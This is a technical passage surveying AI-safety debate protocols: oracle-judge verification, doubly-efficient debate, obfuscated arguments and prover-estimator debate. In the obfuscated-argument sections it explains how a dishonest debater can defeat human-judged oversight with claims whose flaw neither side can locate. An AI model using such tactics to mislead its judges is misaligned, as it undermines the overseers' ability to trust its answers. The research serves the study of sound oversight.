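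The same post considers the assumption that people are wrong on at most an $\varepsilon$-fraction of questions, and warns that this fraction depends on which questions one counts. An expert who errs on 1% of everyday questions could err on most of the questions that come up in a particular computation. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to estimate $\varepsilon$ by comparing ordinary answers with those of expert teams that have more time, in cases where such teams do better.

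### Who can answer at a field point

The low-degree protocol avoids these difficulties, but it requires someone who can evaluate the oracle's polynomial. The owner of a database could do this, though a human expert can't. Chen and colleagues point out that any database, such as the web, has a low-degree extension.

The extension's value at a random point depends on nearly every entry, so the owner would have to read the whole database to answer the verifier's one question. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the question $G(u)$ depends on the prover's polynomial as well as the verifier's random choice. The verifier also has to trust the owner to compute the value correctly. Relying on an owner seems feasible for an archive with a fixed set of records, but the web changes constantly and no single party holds all of it.

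Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model can imitate. The model's degree would have to stay low, which rules out many models because the degree can double with every layer, as in the hash circuits described earlier.

### Questions the paper leaves open

Chen and colleagues have not tested their protocols in experiments. They ask which realistic oversight tasks are robust and whether the protocols can run efficiently in practice. They also want a theoretical model of how redundancy makes a task robust, and other assumptions that would allow single-prover proofs, such as a broader class of learnable oracles.

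In all four protocols, the client has a complete description of the computation and lacks only the time to carry it out. Chen and colleagues' last question is whether any protocol could work when nobody can write such a description, as when a person trains an AI system to do something that people cannot do.

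## What carries over to debate before an oracle judge

Adding a second prover can remove the need for a robust computation or a low-degree oracle, because an opponent can point to the place where a claim goes wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate, in *AI safety via debate*, as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. In its simplest form, it has five steps:

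1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each system is trained to maximize its own chance of winning at the other's expense.

In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate covers only this line of argument, not the beaches or the weather. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

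### Why debate relativizes

If a polynomial-time program replaces the human judge, and both systems play perfectly, debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. The proof uses the game on quantified formulas described earlier. At the end of the game, the judge evaluates the formula on the bits that the players chose. If the formula contains oracle calls, the judge can make them, because every query is an ordinary bit string. DEBATE = PSPACE therefore holds relative to every oracle, whereas the proof of IP = PSPACE requires the oracle's value at a field point.

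The parity example shows how much the opponent helps. Suppose the oracle's answers to eight questions are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. Their parity is 0, but the prover claims it is 1. In each round, the prover states the parity of each half of the disputed questions, and the opponent picks a half that is wrong:

| Disputed questions | Claimed parity | Claims for the two halves | Opponent disputes |
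|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 5 to 8 |
| 5 to 8 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 7 and 8 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 7 |

The judge asks the oracle question 7, gets the answer 1 and rejects the claim. An honest prover would have stated only true parities, so the opponent could only have led the judge to a correct answer.

For a million questions, this takes 20 rounds, and the judge still asks the oracle only one question. With a single prover, the judge would have to ask at least 500,000 to catch one reversed answer half the time. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below $2^n$. The judge adds up the claimed counts, then tests whether one number is prime at the end.

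Sum-check also splits the sum in half in every round. But its verifier has no opponent to point out which half is wrong, so it checks a random combination of the two. These combinations reduce the claim about the sum to a claim about a value at a field point, which the oracle cannot supply.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a version in which the honest side can be efficient. For a computation that takes $T$ steps, uses $S$ bits of memory and may query an oracle, the honest prover runs in $O(T \log T)$ time, and the judge runs in $O(S \log T)$ time and queries the oracle a constant number of times. With a deterministic oracle, the judge always reaches the right answer, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing time.

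The protocol uses bisection, as refereed delegation does, but the parties have different roles. In refereed delegation, both servers send hashes of their states, and the referee compares them to find the disputed half. Here the prover states the full memory contents at the halfway point, and the opponent says which half is wrong. After about $\log_2 T$ rounds, the judge checks the one remaining step, querying the oracle if necessary.

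Sending full states avoids the need for a secure hash function but gives the judge more to read. For a trillion steps and a million bits of memory, the judge reads about 40 million bits, while each server in the hashed version sends 1,280 bytes. Even so, the judge's time grows linearly with the memory $S$, while the single-prover verifier's time for small-memory computations grows roughly as $S^2$.

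Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol in which the judge's time doesn't depend on how much memory the computation uses. The prover writes out the whole computation, the opponent names one faulty step, and the judge reads only the entries that this step uses. The judge's time is $O(l \log T)$, where $l$ is the length of an oracle question. This variant uses cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that don't see one another's answers. With a language model, a developer can create these copies by removing earlier messages from the model's context.

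*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts every bit the judge reads, including the debaters' messages. For a circuit with $s$ gates, $\log_2 s + 3$ bits are enough, which give the number of the disputed gate, its claimed output and its two inputs. The parity of a million answers takes 999,999 gates, so the judge reads 23 bits. No protocol could let the judge read fewer than 20, because the result depends on every answer. These bounds assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

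### When the judge's answers vary

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their theorem to oracles whose answers are random. The prover predicts the probability of each answer, for example that 75% of raters will find a flaw in a scientific study. If the opponent disputes this, the judge collects answers from raters and compares them with the prediction.

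The judge needs on the order of $K^2$ oracle answers, where $K$ bounds how sensitive the computation is to changes in those answers. If every answer's probability shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final result shifts by at most $K\delta$. This saves effort only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. For the parity of a million answers, $K$ is about a million, so the bound gives no saving when the oracle is noisy, although one reliable answer settles the dispute when the oracle is deterministic.

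Even for $K=1$, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers, because it tests the prover's prediction to within a sixth of a percentage point. A sharper analysis could probably reduce this number. As stated, the theorem is evidence about how the required work grows with the length of a task, but it is a poor guide to how much work a real debate would take.

### Which techniques survive

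The earlier sections used a small set of techniques many times. With an oracle judge, they fare as follows:

| Technique | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Yes | The opponent names the false half, so the judge never needs a field point. |
| Checking a single step | Yes | A step contains at most one oracle question, which the judge can ask. |
| Recursion on intermediate states | Yes | A state stores the oracle's answers as ordinary bits. |
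| Arithmetization | No | Nobody has a formula for the oracle to turn into a polynomial. |
| Sum-check | No | The final check needs the oracle's extension at a random point, which depends on nearly every answer. |
| GKR protocol | No | Its verifier has field values where an oracle gate needs bits. |
| Commitments | If the debaters can't find hash collisions | A commitment fixes the record of answers but doesn't show that they are true. |
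| Spot-checks | If the computation is robust | Random checks usually miss a single decisive lie. |
| Proximity proofs | If the computation is robust and shallow between oracle calls | The polynomials encode the written record, and the judge asks the oracle about the few places it reads. |
| Batch verification | If the oracle's answers are already part of the statements, or the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | In the first case, the judge must check the answers separately. In the second, one query can check them all. |

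Debate could use some of the conditional techniques to reduce how much the judge has to read. For example, the prover could send Merkle roots instead of full memory contents, as in refereed delegation.

A protocol with two provers doesn't necessarily relativize. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that Feige and Kilian's protocols for competing provers use algebraic techniques that fail with an oracle. Kol and Raz's protocols, which need very few rounds, build on GKR and have the same problem. Debate therefore can't use these protocols to reduce the number of rounds, and instead uses the plainer method of narrowing a dispute step by step.

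### What brings an honest side to the argument

In refereed delegation, the client has to hire at least one honest server. That server can see a dispute through because it takes at most about one extra run of the program. In a rollup, nobody is hired, and a false result is caught only if a challenger notices it and can afford the bonds.

In debate, the developer runs both systems, so an opponent always appears, but the developer can't assume that either system will argue for the truth. The zero-sum reward is meant to ensure that one does, since a system can win by exposing its opponent's false claims. According to *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), the 2018 paper mentions this game but doesn't formally analyze it. Irving and colleagues do say they hope that honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium, that training can find such an equilibrium, and that the resulting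 systems are about as capable as ones trained without safety measures.

The theorem on doubly-efficient debate shows that the side with the correct answer has a winning strategy that takes about as much work as running the computation itself, but it doesn't show that training will find that strategy. The honest side must also predict how the judge would answer each oracle question, because only the judge's questions go to real people and the debaters rely on their own knowledge of human judgment. If it predicts wrongly, it can lose even though its conclusion is right.

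Chen and colleagues worry about systems with unequal abilities, but similar systems also pose a risk. If both come from the same model, they may share a mistake that neither can point out. This matters after training too, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose trusting the first system's answer whenever the second finds no flaw, without asking a person. Like an optimistic rollup, this arrangement depends on a challenger to object to wrong answers.

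### Obfuscated arguments

Bisection also assumes that the honest side can tell which half of a false claim is wrong. A server can do this by rerunning the program. In doubly-efficient debate, the prover similarly has to write out its whole argument in steps a person could check, even if it found the answer by a much shorter route.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a recursive debate meant to avoid writing out a full record. Suppose a model reaches its answer in 1,000 steps, and justifying each step to a person would take 1,000 simpler steps. A full record would have a million steps. In a recursive debate, the prover writes down its own 1,000 steps, the opponent disputes one, and the prover expands only that step. Together they write about 2,000 steps.

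However, a prover can now make claims that it can't check. For example, let $x$ be a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes of equal length. The prover claims that $x$ is prime. In support, it divides the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt{x}$ into ten ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor of $x$. Exactly one of these ten statements is false.

The opponent can show that $x$ isn't prime, because fast tests detect this without finding a factor. For instance, if 15 were prime, $2^{14}$ would leave remainder 1 when divided by 15, but it leaves 4. Finding the range that contains the factor is much harder. Anyone who could do this repeatedly could factor $x$, which is believed to be infeasible for numbers of this size.

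The opponent therefore has to guess. If it picks a wrong range, everything the prover says from then on is true, and the judge rules for the prover. Narrowing the ranges to single numbers takes about 308 rounds, so the opponent's chance of guessing right every time is about one in $10^{308}$. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either. In an obfuscated argument like this one, both sides can know that there is a flaw, but neither can find it.

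The theorem on doubly-efficient debate is still correct, because it would require the prover to write out a test of every possible factor, which no prover could do. But the theorem doesn't help with obfuscated arguments of this kind. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* reports that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

One proposed remedy was to let the opponent test the prover. The opponent could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of the prover which range contains a factor of the product. This would expose a prover that falsely claims it can answer such questions. The test works only if the opponent can create problems with known solutions that look just like the disputed one. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, creating a solved example is as hard as solving one.

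### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, from 2025, the opponent no longer has to locate the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the opponent, now called the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a question the judge can answer. The prover gains points for correctly identifying an error in the estimator's probabilities and loses points for getting the direction wrong.

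In the prime example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. The original claim is then false, but each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. If the correct answer were then revealed, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 once, so on average it would gain nothing from an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

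The guarantee for an honest prover requires that the prover can answer the subclaims in its own argument and that the argument is stable. Stability with parameter $\rho$ means that if each subclaim's answer has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of the studies on a drug show that it works, the claim that most of them show this has $\rho = 4$. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the original definition of stability.

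The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. With $q$ subclaims at each level, its computation includes a factor of $q2^{3q}$, which is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten. The computation also grows with the square of the precision needed to detect the honest prover's reward, which can be as small as $1/\rho^{d+1}$ after $d$ levels.

The parity of a million answers has $\rho=2$ and $d=20$ when the prover splits the questions in half each time. The smallest reward is $2^{-21}$, and the precision requirement alone multiplies the estimator's computation by more than four trillion. Writing out all the answers would take far less computation. Prover-estimator debate saves work only when the conclusion depends on many pieces of evidence and no small group of them can overturn it. This is a substantial restriction, because a long proof fails if any step fails.

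### Borrowing from proofs with several provers

An estimator supplies only numbers, so prover-estimator debate gives up the counterarguments of the original proposal. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) poses two questions about this:

- Could a protocol restore counterarguments, and perhaps cross-examination, while still coping with obfuscated arguments?
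- Could results or techniques from interactive proofs with several provers help?

The algebraic part of those proofs is unlikely to help, because it fails with an oracle. Questioning provers separately and comparing their answers is more promising. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano's cross-examination already does this for debate, and it lets debaters with unlimited computing power settle problems in NEXP rather than only those in PSPACE.

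However, checking for consistency isn't enough to detect an obfuscated argument. Separate copies of the prover can all say that a given range contains no factor, whether or not this is true. A successful protocol would probably have to both question separate copies and penalize claims that the prover can't know to be true.

UK AISI also asks whether an honest outcome is possible when the estimator has less computing power, and whether methods like error correction could make unstable arguments stable. Error correction works well when mistakes are random, but a dishonest debater can choose where to make them.
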